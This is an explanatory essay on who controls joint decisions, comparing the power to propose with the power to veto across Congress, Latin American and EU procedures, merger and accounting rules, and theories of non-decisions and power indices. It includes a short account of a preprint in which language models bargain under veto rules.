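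### Where committees in Congress get their power

Committees of the US Congress can both propose and block legislation, and political scientists have disagreed about which of these powers matters. They debated the question in the *American Political Science Review* in 1987.

Shepsle and Weingast traced the power of House committees to the conference at the end of the legislative process. They looked there because a majority of the House can force a bill out of committee or amend it on the floor. Many scholars thought members refrained from doing so out of respect for each other's committees, but Shepsle and Weingast doubted that respect alone would be enough when members were so often tempted to override a committee.

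In the standing example, suppose the committee wants 0.3, the House wants 1, and the fallback is 0. If the committee has only the first move, the House will amend any bill to 1. The committee prefers 0 to 1, so it holds the bill back. If the committee also has a veto at the end, the House will amend the bill only to 0.6. If the committee can rewrite the bill at the end, and the House must accept or reject the result, the committee can write 0.3 and the House will accept.

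As Shepsle and Weingast note, the conference gives committees both a veto at the end and the right to write the last offer. The veto explains why the House does not go past 0.6, but only the right to write the last offer can bring the outcome down to 0.3. Much of the power that Shepsle and Weingast attribute to the veto may therefore come from the right to write the last offer.

They offered some evidence that committees control the conference stage. In the conferences they counted from 1981 to 1983, only 14 of more than 2,500 members came from outside the committees responsible for the bill. They also pointed out that bills a majority forced out of committee almost never became law, as members would expect if the committee could still stop a bill later.

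In *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast, 1987), Keith Krehbiel replied that committees had never had a final veto that the chamber could not get around. In his view, the parent chambers constrain committees a great deal. Shepsle and Weingast defended their model, but their own article describes how the chambers can avoid the veto by sending a bill back and forth until one accepts the other's version. As many as three quarters of public laws never reach a conference. Shepsle and Weingast anticipated this objection by noting that nearly all major bills did go to conference.

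The disagreement is about whether a majority can realistically avoid the conference when it dislikes what the committee will do there. If the majority can, the committee's influence must come from earlier advantages, such as writing the first draft and knowing more about the subject, and the chamber can withdraw its cooperation. If the majority cannot, the committee's rights at the conference stage give it real power. A later change in procedure could help settle the question. LegBranch's *Whither the Conference Committee?* describes research finding that, by the time Republicans won both chambers in 2014, the parties had taken over this last stage from the committees on most major bills. If Shepsle and Weingast are right, committees should have lost much of their influence as a result.

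### Rights that combine refusing and proposing

Some Latin American presidents can return a bill with changes as well as reject it, a power known as an amendatory veto. Under Ecuador's 2008 constitution, a president who objects to part of a bill must send the National Assembly an alternative text. The Assembly can accept it by a simple majority or insist on its own version with the votes of two thirds of its members. If the Assembly does nothing for thirty days, the president's text becomes law.

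The amendatory veto makes a large difference in the example with the override. The president wants 0.3, most of the legislature wants 1, and the member whose vote completes the two-thirds needed to override wants 0.4. With an ordinary veto, the legislature could get 0.8. With an amendatory veto, the president can answer a bill for 0.8 with a text for 0.3, which the decisive member will prefer. The legislature does best to pass 0.4 at the start, because the decisive member would back that bill against any other text. The president could answer any higher bill with a lower text that this member likes at least as well. The right to amend thus moves the outcome 0.4 closer to what the president wants, even though no one's preferences have changed. Despite its name, the amendatory veto gives its holder a power to propose.

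The cooperation procedure, which the Single European Act introduced in 1987, let the European Parliament propose amendments at the second reading. If the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, adopted them, the governments in the Council could accept them by a qualified majority but could change them only by unanimity. Tsebelis argued in *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* (1994) that this made the Parliament an agenda setter under certain conditions.

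Suppose the Parliament proposes 0.6 and the fallback is 0. The government whose vote completes the qualified majority wants 0.3, so it is barely willing to accept 0.6. It would rather reduce the figure, but a government that wants 0.9 refuses any reduction. The Parliament gets 0.6 because its amendment is easier to accept than to change.

This power also depended on attendance and on the other institutions. The Parliament needed an absolute majority of its members to propose an amendment, so if a quarter of them were absent, two thirds of those present had to agree. Attendance was so poor that its leaders concentrated votes on Wednesdays. Peter Moser objected in 1996 that the conditions for this power were stricter than Tsebelis had suggested. One possible reason is that an amendment needed the Commission's support, and a Commission that wanted 0.6 could have put it in its original draft.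 The Parliament's right to propose amendments therefore mattered most if something had changed since the draft, or if the Commission had misjudged what the governments would accept.

The Maastricht Treaty then gave the Parliament a veto under a new procedure, codecision. Tsebelis did not see this as a clear gain, though many people did. In his simplified account, the Council now made the last offer, which the Parliament could only accept or reject. With the same preferences and a fallback of 0, the Council would offer 0.3 and the Parliament would accept, so the Parliament would lose by giving up its right to propose in exchange for a veto. Others disputed this at the time. The comparison depends on how often the conditions for the earlier power were met, whereas the Parliament could use its veto regardless of the Commission's view.

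### Vetoes in merger law and accounting

Lawyers and accountants also have to decide whether a right to refuse amounts to control, and they have reached different answers for different purposes.

EU merger law defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a company. Under the European Commission's 2008 guidance, the Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice, a shareholder can have this influence through vetoes alone. For example, an investor who owns half of a company, with the rest divided among many small investors, cannot impose a budget or a business plan but can block both. The Commission calls this negative sole control, because the investor can create a deadlock on strategic decisions. The investor has this control even if it never uses its veto. If it later gains the power to impose decisions as well, the Commission does not treat this as a change of control.

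Under the Notice, a veto counts as control only if it concerns matters like the budget, the business plan, major investments or the choice of senior managers. The Notice excludes the usual rights that protect a minority investor's money, such as a veto on winding up the company or increasing its capital.

The accounting standard IFRS 10 sets out when one company must include another in its consolidated accounts. Under the standard, an investor has power over another company only if its rights give it the current ability to direct the activities that most affect that company's returns. Merely protective rights give no power and do not prevent someone else from having it. For instance, a bank that can stop a borrower from taking on risky new business does not control the borrower.

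The merger rules and IFRS 10 agree about protective vetoes. They differ on an investor who can block the budget but cannot set it, as in the example of the company with many small shareholders. Under the merger rules, this investor has control. Under IFRS 10, it would ordinarily lack power because it cannot direct anything on its own, although its veto may also mean that nobody else has power. If a contract requires two investors to agree on the main decisions, this is joint control under a companion standard, IFRS 11.

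The difference fits the purpose of each rule. Merger control exists to catch deals that could reduce competition. A competitor that can block a company's plans may be able to stop it from expanding or cutting prices, which can harm customers even if the competitor never writes a plan itself. Consolidated accounts show investors which assets and debts a group of companies runs as a single business. Including a company that the group could obstruct but not run would mislead them.

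## The view that control lies in what is never put forward

The setter model and the theory of veto players both start from a proposal that one party makes and another can refuse. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied local power in much the same way. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he examined decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, about party nominations, urban redevelopment and public schools, noting who initiated the measures that passed and who vetoed measures that others wanted. Different people prevailed on different subjects, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Scholars who shared this view called themselves pluralists. Sociologists who studied other American towns, often by asking residents who had the most influence, usually found a small group in charge.

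Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, argued that the sociologists and the pluralists had both chosen methods that determined their answers in advance. They agreed with the pluralists' criticisms of the sociologists, but thought the pluralists had noticed only one "face" of power. The other face, they wrote in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), is the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A researcher could know who proposed and who vetoed every measure in New Haven and still miss a subject that nobody there dared to raise.

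### Non-decisions

A non-decision occurs when prevailing values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the threat of force keep a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This is different from deciding to do nothing. A council that debates a new road and rejects it has made a decision, but if the people who want the road never ask for it because they expect the council to ignore them, the result is a non-decision.

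Bachrach and Baratz explain how this happens using the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias", which refers to the way a community's customs and procedures favour some demands and discourage others before anyone votes. Their example comes from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of Springdale, a small American town. The town's school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves because they knew that rural values prevailed, that few of the leaders were professionals, and that the town settled every matter by unanimous vote.

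A count of proposals and refusals in Springdale would not have included the administrators' grievances, because the administrators decided to keep quiet about them. No decision by the town's leaders about the grievances caused that silence, though according to Bachrach and Baratz, the leaders may have sustained the bias indirectly and even unconsciously. A right to refuse would not have helped the administrators either. They wanted a change, and a rule that lets everyone block, such as the town's tradition of unanimity, makes changes harder to get.

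Sometimes a submerged issue comes into the open, as the demands of Black Americans in the South had shortly before the article appeared. Those who benefit from the bias then have to use it directly and deliberately against the people who want change. This puts the bias itself at risk, because others can now see and contest it.

### Whether anyone can study what did not happen

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the objection that a non-decision is a non-event and so cannot be observed. They granted that it is invisible, but argued that a researcher can find out that people have a grievance and observe the customs that discourage them from raising it. The researcher must then infer from behaviour why people stayed silent, as courts do when they judge a defendant's intent. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that their approach was less workable than Dahl's, but defended it as covering more of what happens.

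In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) accepted that the idea of nondecisions points to areas that researchers may have neglected, but thought that it had not become a useful tool and required nothing that the ordinary study of decisions could not supply. He also thought that it conflated covert control, in which someone deliberately keeps a matter quiet, with a mobilization of bias, which may be no one's doing and may work against the people in charge as easily as for them.

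Bachrach and Baratz (1975), in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, replied that Debnam contradicted himself. He held that the methods used to study decisions could detect non-decisions, yet he also described them as non-events that nobody can observe. The reply is effective against the claim that non-decisions cannot be studied, but less so against the charge of confusion, which matters more for the question of control. A chairman who hides a letter of complaint has exercised control. If someone with a complaint never writes because the town has always voted unanimously, that custom has influenced the outcome, but it is unclear which person, if any, controlled it.

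Researchers can study silence by comparing places. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) examined what affected the rise of pollution as a public issue in 51 American cities. If two cities have similar air and only one of them debates it, the silence in the other needs an explanation. Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity, but objected that a comparison on this scale reduced the cities to statistics and gave up the study of a community as a whole. This is a fair objection to what the method leaves out, but it does not make the silence harder to observe.

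In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the philosopher Steven Lukes went further and added a third dimension of power, the shaping of what people want. In the running example, the proposer wants 1, the blocker wants 0.3 and the fallback is 0, so the proposer can get at most 0.6. If the proposer could persuade the blocker to want 0.8 instead, the blocker would accept 1 willingly, and a search would find neither a refusal nor a hidden grievance. But people also change their minds for good reasons. To call the change an exercise of power, an observer has to say what the blocker would otherwise have wanted, or what is really in the blocker's interest, and both are hard to establish. In their reply to Debnam, Bachrach and Baratz acknowledged that they may have been wrong to rely on people's own view of their interests.

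### Putting an option up and keeping one out

The idea of a second face of power divides agenda power into proposing and gatekeeping, which in effect blocks a proposal before the vote. A party may be strong in one and weak in the other. In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins based a theory of the US House of Representatives on this distinction. They call the right to delay or veto a bill negative agenda power, and the right to propose a bill or speed it up positive agenda power.

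Many scholars had argued that the majority party has little power, because its members vote as they and their constituents prefer. On this view, each bill should end up at the median House member's position, whichever party is in charge. Cox and McCubbins answered that this describes one vote on one issue, while a Congress faces many issues and the majority party influences which of them reach a vote. For example, a committee chair can refuse to hold hearings, or the Speaker can delay a bill.

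Suppose the median member of the House wants 0.5 on every issue and the majority party wants 0.3. The House amends any bill it receives to 0.5, and the party does not pressure anyone's vote. The table shows four existing policies. In the third column, the party can keep bills from reaching the floor. In the last column, it cannot, but it can veto a bill after the House has amended it.

| Existing policy | Does the party prefer 0.5 to it? | Result if the party can keep bills out | Result if the party has a veto at the end |
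|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | No | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | No | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With no gate and no veto, all four policies would end at 0.5. When the party can keep bills from reaching a vote, the average is 0.4, which is closer to what it wants. Yet the only two bills that reach a vote pass at 0.5, where the median member wants them. Someone who studied only the votes would conclude that the party had no influence.

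Like an ordinary veto, the gate can block changes but cannot bring them about. The party would like all four policies to be at 0.3, but it cannot get any of them there because the House would amend the bill. Cox and McCubbins likewise expect the majority to preserve existing policies whether or not its members agree with one another, but to change policies more successfully when they are united. In their view, members who disagree want to limit each other's right to propose, and can do so only by strengthening everyone's right to block. Much of the party's value then lies in keeping divisive issues from a vote. Members who agree are more willing to let their leaders propose.

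One objection to this theory is that a majority of the House can force a bill out of committee, so no bill is really blocked. Cox and McCubbins reply that doing so usually takes too much time and effort to be practical. They consider the idea that a majority can always get its bill an interesting benchmark, but not a description of how the House works. *Setting the Agenda* quotes Dennis Hastert, who was Speaker in 2003, as saying that he did not feel comfortable scheduling controversial legislation unless he knew that his own side had the votes.

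The last column of the table illustrates Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel's finding that a veto is better than a gate for the participants taken together. When the existing policy is 0.2, the gate leaves it there, but with a veto the House moves it to 0.4, the highest value the party will accept. The party likes 0.4 as much as 0.2, and the median member likes it much more. The other three results are the same in both columns.

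If a veto is at least as good for everyone as gatekeeping power, rules that create gatekeepers should be unusual. *Gatekeeping* surveys governmental institutions and finds that written gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent, even though political scientists routinely assume them in their models. This finding is compatible with Cox and McCubbins's account of the House, because the delays they describe are practices that a majority could in principle overturn. It also suggests that gatekeeping often depends on other people's reluctance to challenge it, much as it did in Springdale.

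The table's comparison may also miss a reason to prefer a gate to a veto. A party that uses a veto has to oppose the bill in public, and some of its members may have constituents who like it. If the bill never leaves committee, those members avoid that public opposition. The table assumes that refusing in public does a party no harm, so the advantage of the veto may be smaller in practice.

The state legislatures of Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin record which organisations support or oppose a bill, even if it never reaches the floor. *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping* (Thieme 2021) used these positions to estimate where existing policy stood on bills that received a floor vote and on bills that did not. Earlier tests lacked such estimates and were open to selection bias, because the bills that reach a vote are the ones that gatekeepers let through.

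Thieme found substantial evidence of gatekeeping, although not always by the majority party. The data supported the partisan account in the Iowa House and the Wisconsin Assembly. In the other chambers, the data did not distinguish it from an account in which party plays no role. The study partly answers the objection about non-events, because it measures options that never came to a vote. However, it covers only introduced bills on which lobbyists took a position. A bill that nobody drafted because its supporters expected it to fail would not appear in the data.

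### Language models with a veto

Laboratory games avoid this gap because the researcher writes the full list of options. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) uses such a game with AI models in place of people. It is a small, single-author preprint, so its results are preliminary, but its design separates the right to refuse an option from the right to propose one.

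In the main games, the language model Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. Each game had four plans, one of which was the fallback. The proposer's most profitable plan helped two groups at the expense of the third, and the other two plans were compromises that helped everyone. The representative whose group stood to lose could publicly make a non-binding request for one plan. The proposer then made a single offer, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, the fallback took effect.

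The table gives the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Group that stood to lose | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise that the second representative asked for | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan that the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second representative's no vote saved its group nine points. The group ended up with 42, although the plan it had asked for would have given it 58 and made the other two groups better off too. A record of the vote would show only that the second representative blocked a deal.

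Ali ran 60 games in the final experiment, each with two copies of the proposer, so there were 120 offers. In every game, the representative at risk asked for a plan that would help all three groups. The proposers made 83 offers that would have harmed its group, and it refused all of them. The other 37 offers helped everyone, and all of them passed. The veto therefore protected the group from loss every time, but it did not let the representative put the better plan to a vote, because only the proposer could do that.

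Both copies of the proposer had the payoffs, the request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. The only difference was that one also had a count of how many groups each plan would help. Without the count, 6 of the 60 games ended in an agreement that helped everyone. With it, 31 did, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95 percent interval 18.8 to 58.5). In 26 games the agreement passed only with the count, and in one game only without it. Both copies played the same games, so differences between games cannot explain the result.

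These proposers did not control the outcome in the way the setter model describes. A proposer in that model would have offered the compromise worth 57 to its own group, the most it could get the others to accept. The proposer in the table asked for 77 and got 41. Keeping the better plans off the ballot helped nobody, unlike when a party holds back a bill to protect a policy it likes. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a random choice would have picked such a plan half the time, and even the proposers with the count did only about as well. If the proposer had always passed the request on, a plan that helped everyone would have reached a vote in all 60 games.

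An earlier part of the study used a different model, GPT-4.1, to compare voting rules in 12 games with conflicting interests. Ali ran each game under two message conditions, which gave 24 final offers per rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and each made one group lose points. When all three representatives had to agree, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. The veto mostly replaced a harmful deal with no deal. In the games that required unanimity, the other two representatives could make counteroffers, but none of their 24 counteroffers named the compromise, so the proposer was not always the only one to overlook it.

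The experiment has several limits. One model played every role within each study, the payoffs were known, and voters saw a direct comparison between the offer and the fallback, so it was easy to refuse correctly. Ali chose the later designs after seeing the earlier results and did not correct for the number of comparisons across the whole project. A proposer could also have succeeded by picking any plan marked with a three, without thinking about votes. The results show that a veto can coexist with missed agreements, but not how often this happens among people.

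The refusals also illustrate Bachrach and Baratz's distinction between having an instrument of power and having power. They define one party as having power over another only if the two disagree and the other gives way for fear of a penalty. If the penalty has to be carried out, the threat has failed. By this standard, a representative that refused 83 harmful offers protected its group but had no power over the proposer in those games, because the prospect of a refusal had not changed the offers.

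### Why an option is missing

Someone who accepts the second face of power has to test for control by looking at the options that never came up, as well as the offers and answers. Every decision leaves out countless possibilities, so the test should count only those that were feasible and that at least one party preferred to both the offer and the fallback. Requests are good evidence of such options, as in Ali's games, and so are grievances that people describe in private, as in Springdale. The same test applies to AI tools that choose which options a person sees.

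However, a missing option does not by itself show who had control. In the standing example, the proposer offers 0.6 and never offers 0.3 or 1. The blocker would like 0.3 best, but the proposer has no reason to offer it, so its absence is a sign of the proposer's power. The proposer does not offer 1 because the blocker would refuse it, so that absence is a sign of the blocker's power.

Bachrach and Baratz recognised this problem, drawing on the political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions". If a president sends Congress only bills that a majority will like, Congress may pass them all, but this hardly shows that the president has power over Congress. The president holds back the other bills because of what Congress wants. A list of missing options therefore needs an explanation of whose wishes kept each one out.

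## The view that control belongs to the party whose wishes change the result

The sensitivity test can be used to find out whose wishes matter in any joint decision. An observer keeps the rules and everyone else's wishes the same, changes what one party wants by a small amount, and checks whether the outcome changes. Take the president who sends Congress only the bills it will like. If a change in what Congress wants would lead the president to send different bills, the wishes of Congress affect the law. If the same bills would pass despite a change in what the president wants, the president's wishes do not affect it.

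On this view, control depends on what both parties want and on what happens if they don't agree. Either party may have control, and in some cases neither does, so the right to propose or to refuse does not amount to control in itself.

### The power to start something and the power to stop it

The test grew out of attempts to measure how much power a voting rule gives each member of a committee or parliament. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, distinguished the power to initiate action from the power to prevent it. He listed every way the members could divide into yes and no, counted each division once, and looked for those in which a single vote changes the result.

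Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, sets out the three measures in the better-known 1971 version of Coleman's article. With *n* members there are 2ⁿ possible divisions, of which *w* lead to action. In *h* of those *w* divisions, action depends on one particular member's yes. The power of the whole body to act is *w*/2ⁿ. The member's power to prevent action is *h*/*w*, the share of successful divisions that would fail if the member switched to no. The member's power to initiate action is *h*/(2ⁿ − *w*), the share of failed divisions that would succeed if the member switched to yes.

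Two parties can vote yes or no in four combinations. If both must agree, only one combination leads to action, and either party could stop it by switching to no, so each has a power to prevent action of 1. The other three combinations lead to no action. Each party could change that result by switching its own vote only where the other votes yes, which is one combination of the three, so its power to initiate action is 1/3. The table compares this rule with two others.

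| Rule | Power of the pair to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 1/4 | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Either may act alone | 3/4 | 1/3 each | 1 each |
| One party decides alone | 1/2 | 1 for that party, 0 for the other | 1 for that party, 0 for the other |

Some rules let either party act alone. A fire alarm works this way, since anyone can set it off and nobody can easily stop them. Coleman used the same reasoning to explain why pollution is hard to control. Any farmer beside a stream can pollute it, but a decision to clean it up is likely to need a majority. The United States can veto certain important decisions at the International Monetary Fund, but it may have little power to initiate them.

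Coleman's measures give the proposer and the blocker the same scores, because nothing happens unless both agree. "Initiating" in his sense means adding the vote that makes a proposal pass, not writing the proposal. Coleman said that his analysis of the rules was not enough to predict behaviour.

The best-known indices of voting power have the same limitation. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, explains them with a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two members can pass a proposal. The Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose devised before Banzhaf, is the share of all combinations of the other voters in which a member's support would tip the result. Each member tips two of the four combinations, which gives a score of 1/2. The Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders of the voters in which a member's vote completes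 a majority, which is 1/3 for each member. By either measure, the member with 15 percent of the votes has as much power as the member with 48 percent.

Coleman rejected the Shapley–Shubik index because it comes from a theory of players who bargain over the division of a prize. He argued that most collective decisions produce an action, such as a new law, whose effects the members cannot divide among themselves. Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting power measurement*, trace much of the confusion about voting power to writers who treated influence over a decision as a share of a prize. Kalandrakis's committees do divide a sum of money, so a member's expected share is a reasonable measure of power there. In the standing example, the two parties choose one level of spending for both, so the question is who influences that level.

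### Small changes in what each party wants

Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett criticised power indices in the 1990s for leaving out what voters want, the procedure they follow and the strategies they use. Napel and Widgrén (2004), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, replied with a measure that includes all three. They work out the outcome the procedure will produce given everyone's ideal points, then shift one player's ideal point slightly and work it out again. The player's power is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the ideal point, or mathematically, the derivative of the first with respect to the second.

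In a committee of three that decides by majority, where any member may make proposals, the outcome is the middle member's ideal point. If the middle member wants slightly more, the committee chooses that much more, so the middle member has a power of 1. The others have a power of 0, since small changes in their wishes don't change the outcome.

In the running example, a single proposer wants 1 and offers the smaller of 1 and 2*v* − *q*, where *v* is the blocker's ideal point and *q* is the fallback. The table covers three cases.

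| Blocker's ideal point | Fallback | Outcome | Outcome if the blocker wants 0.01 more | Outcome if the proposer wants 0.01 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the blocker wants 0.3 and the fallback is 0, the outcome moves two units for each unit the blocker's ideal point moves. A small change in the proposer's ideal point has no effect, because a proposer that wants 0.99 instead of 1 still asks for 0.6, the most the blocker will accept. The proposer gets the whole benefit of the agreement, as in the setter model, but the blocker's wishes determine where the agreement lies.

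When the blocker wants 0.6, it would accept anything up to 1.2, so the proposer proposes its own ideal point. The figures are 0 for the blocker and 1 for the proposer. When the fallback lies between the two ideal points, neither party can move it, so both figures are 0.

A figure of 2 is less of an advantage than it seems. Napel and Widgrén ask whether a player could alter the outcome, and whether that change would match the change in the player's wishes in both size and direction. The blocker in the standing example can alter the outcome in the direction it wants, but not by the right amount. If it wants 0.01 more, it gets 0.02 more, so its distance from the outcome grows from 0.3 to 0.31. Its wishes move the result, but it cannot choose where the result ends up. A proposer with a power of 1 gets exactly the change it wants.

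To compare the roles in general, Napel and Widgrén average over many possible sets of wishes. In their example, a proposer makes a single offer to five voters and needs four of them. The fallback is 0, and every ideal point is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The proposer can do without the most reluctant voter, so the voter with the second-lowest ideal point decides how much will pass. The proposer's average power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. If the five voters act as one body with the decisive voter's wishes, that body's power is 0.75, more than the proposer's.

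Replacing the five voters with a single blocker reverses the order. The proposer gets its own ideal point three quarters of the time, for an average power of 0.75. In the remaining quarter the blocker has a power of 2, for an average of 0.5. The single blocker does worse than the five voters because the second-lowest of five ideal points tends to be lower than one chosen at random, and a blocker with a low ideal point constrains the proposer more often. If the fallback is also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it lies between the two ideal points a third of the time, and the proposer's average falls to 0.5 and the blocker's to 0.33. The test therefore does not show that either role has more control in general, because the result depends on the voting rule and on how likely each set of wishes is. Real wishes are rarely spread as evenly as these calculations assume.

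### Control, benefit and luck

Someone can get the result they want without influencing it. Suppose a bystander with no part in the standing example wants 0.6. The outcome is what the bystander wants, but it would have been the same if the bystander had wanted something else.

The political philosopher Brian Barry made this distinction in a 1980 article that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. According to *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005), Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying raises that probability. He defined power as the ability to change what would otherwise have happened in the direction you want. An actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. In Lukes and Haglund's example from American foreign policy, if Mexico's interests tend to match those of the United States more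 closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful for that reason.

Napel and Widgrén used the distinction to criticise an earlier index by Bernard Steunenberg and colleagues, which rated a player as more powerful the closer outcomes came, on average, to that player's ideal point. They describe a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, subject to a majority vote. The leader's little brother may come along but has no vote. Because the brothers often like the same things, the little brother usually enjoys the afternoon more than the boys who vote, so the index would rate him as more powerful than them. Averaging over many afternoons does not fix this, because the brothers' tastes remain similar.

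According to Napel, if each voter is equally likely to say yes or no, independently of the others, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half of his or her Banzhaf index. A person with no vote would still agree with the result half the time by luck, and each member of the three-person council would agree three quarters of the time. Under these assumptions, success measures power exactly, but it doesn't when people's wishes resemble one another, as the brothers' do.

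By Barry's definition, the proposer in the standing example has power and is not just lucky, because its offer moves the outcome towards what it wants. If the proposer made no offer, the outcome would be 0, and if the blocker had the right to propose, it would be 0.3. The blocker has power too, because its right to refuse moves the outcome from 1 to 0.6. Barry's definition is therefore broader than the sensitivity test, which gives the proposer a score of 0 here.

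Keith Dowding, a political scientist who developed Barry's idea, defined power as a disposition that stays the same whatever other people want. By contrast, the blocker's sensitivity falls from 2 to 0 if its own ideal point rises from 0.3 to 0.6, or if the proposer's ideal point drops below 0.6. Napel and Widgrén's measure for a single case is therefore closer to Barry's decisiveness than to power in Dowding's sense. Their averages come closer to Dowding's idea because they cover many possible sets of wishes.

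Dowding also argued that some groups are systematically lucky, because the way society is organised gives them what they want without effort. His example is capitalists in a democracy, who rarely need to defend capitalism because elections give politicians little reason to abandon it. Lukes and Haglund object that politicians' electoral prospects depend heavily on what businesses do, so businesses constrain governments by carrying on as usual. On the sensitivity test, businesses have influence, even without doing anything political, if governments would change policy when businesses wanted a different one, and are merely lucky if governments would keep the same policy. Nobody can rerun a country's politics to find out, but Lukes and Haglund point to the differences in income and welfare between Scandinavia and other capitalist countries as evidence that political choices matter.

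### Control without refusals

A veto can lower an offer that nobody refuses, so the wishes of a blocker who never refuses may determine every outcome or have no influence at all. Suppose that two people each approve a hundred proposals. The first compares each offer with the fallback, and the proposer, knowing this, offers 0.6. The second signs everything without reading it, and the proposer, knowing this too, offers 1. Their records are identical, but if the first person's preferred outcome rose from 0.3 to 0.31, the next offer would rise to 0.62, while a change in the second person's wishes would leave the next offer at 1.

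Frequent refusals are not good evidence of control either. Oregon's school boards lost many first votes because they misjudged what voters would accept, and the voters would have had just as much power if the boards had judged correctly.

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains how someone can have control without intervening. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), he compares the people in a democracy to both the author and the editor of a text. As authors, they together elect representatives who compete to propose policies. As editors, they can challenge a law or decision separately, as individuals or groups, before an impartial body with the power to change it.

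A newspaper's editors have three kinds of control over what its authors write. They have interventional control when they reject an article, amend it or negotiate changes. They have inhibitory control when authors avoid writing what they expect the editors to reject. They also have virtual control over articles that they publish unchanged, because they could have stepped in and so share responsibility for the result. Pettit thinks that citizens who can contest government decisions have all three. Even an unchallenged law has its final form partly because nobody challenged it.

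Two of these kinds of control have counterparts in the standing example. The offer of 0.6 shows inhibitory control, since the proposer holds back from asking for 1. A blocker who wants 0.6 has virtual control. It accepts an offer of 1, and small changes in its wishes would not change the offer, but if its ideal point fell below 0.5, the proposer would have to offer less. The sensitivity test gives this blocker a score of 0 and so does not detect its virtual control.

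Pettit's case for editorial control depends on what he thinks democracy is for. If its purpose is to express the people's collective will, elections and referendums are what matter. If its purpose is to make government follow reasons that the whole public accepts as relevant, a government can err by overlooking a policy those reasons support or by adopting one that serves only a majority or a well-connected few. Elections mainly guard against oversights. Since a majority or an elite can use elections to serve itself, people also need a way to contest what the government does. Someone who cares only about which policies come up for decision would have little reason to accept this argument.

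The argument also does not show that editing is enough. Pettit wants the people to have both roles, and an editor who only rejects articles cannot make up for a good one that nobody writes. His form of contestation also differs from a veto. A citizen who objects to a law can have it reviewed, but the reviewers decide, whereas a blocker in the setter model can refuse for any reason. Pettit does count the Roman tribunes and Harrington's popular assembly as editors, and their powers were closer to a veto, although Harrington thought of the assembly as the body that decided.

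Editors can also gain control by setting guidelines before anyone writes. If the blocker in the standing example could bind itself to refuse anything above 0.3, the proposer would offer 0.3, since that is better for it than 0. The blocker would then get exactly what it wants without writing the proposal. This only works if the blocker keeps its word. It would be better off accepting an offer of 0.4 than going back to 0, and a proposer who expects it to give in will ignore the guideline.

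### What the test leaves out

The result of the sensitivity test depends on the size of the change. In the standing example, the proposer's ideal point can fall from 1 to 0.6 without any effect, but below 0.6 the outcome follows it exactly, so a proposer who wanted only 0.2 would offer 0.2. Napel and Widgrén mention Matthew Braham's suggestion to measure power by the smallest change that would affect the outcome, which could help. Here, any change in the blocker's ideal point would affect the outcome, while the proposer's would have to move by more than 0.4. If the blocker wanted 0.6 instead, its ideal point would have to move by more than 0.1, so this measure would record its virtual control as well.

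It also matters whether the observer changes what a party wants or what it does. If the proposer offered 0.59 by mistake, the outcome would be 0.59, and if the blocker refused by mistake, it would be 0. Both parties' actions can therefore change the outcome, but only the blocker's wishes can. Napel and Widgrén consider both versions. Changing wishes seems closer to what people mean by control, because it excludes accidents. But it leaves out that the proposer could have offered any figure from 0 to 0.6 and chose the one best for itself.

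Changing the rules gives yet another answer. Suppose the fallback is 0.5, the blocker wants 0.3 and the other party wants 1. Both parties score 0 on the sensitivity test, yet the outcome would jump to 1 if the blocker lost its right to refuse, which is one of the largest effects the veto can have. The test shows whose wishes the outcome follows, but measuring what a right is worth requires taking it away and comparing the results.

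Outside a model, an observer can rarely change anyone's wishes and has to compare cases instead. Kiewiet and McCubbins made a similar comparison using presidents' budget requests, although an observer making such a comparison can mistake a bargaining tactic for a wish.

The most serious difficulty is that one party may have shaped the other's wishes, which Lukes called the third dimension of power. If the proposer in the standing example persuades the blocker to want 0.5 instead of 0.3, the outcome rises from 0.6 to 1. Each shift of 0.01 in the blocker's wishes gains the proposer 0.02, so the proposer has the most reason to change those wishes when the outcome is most sensitive to them. Lukes and Haglund give an example from Thomas Frank's account of politics in Kansas. Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax, which falls on inherited wealth, as a way to help small farmers,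 although farms made up only a tiny percentage of the property it taxed. If a farmer voted for repeal for this reason, the farmer's wishes influenced the result, but the campaign had shaped them.

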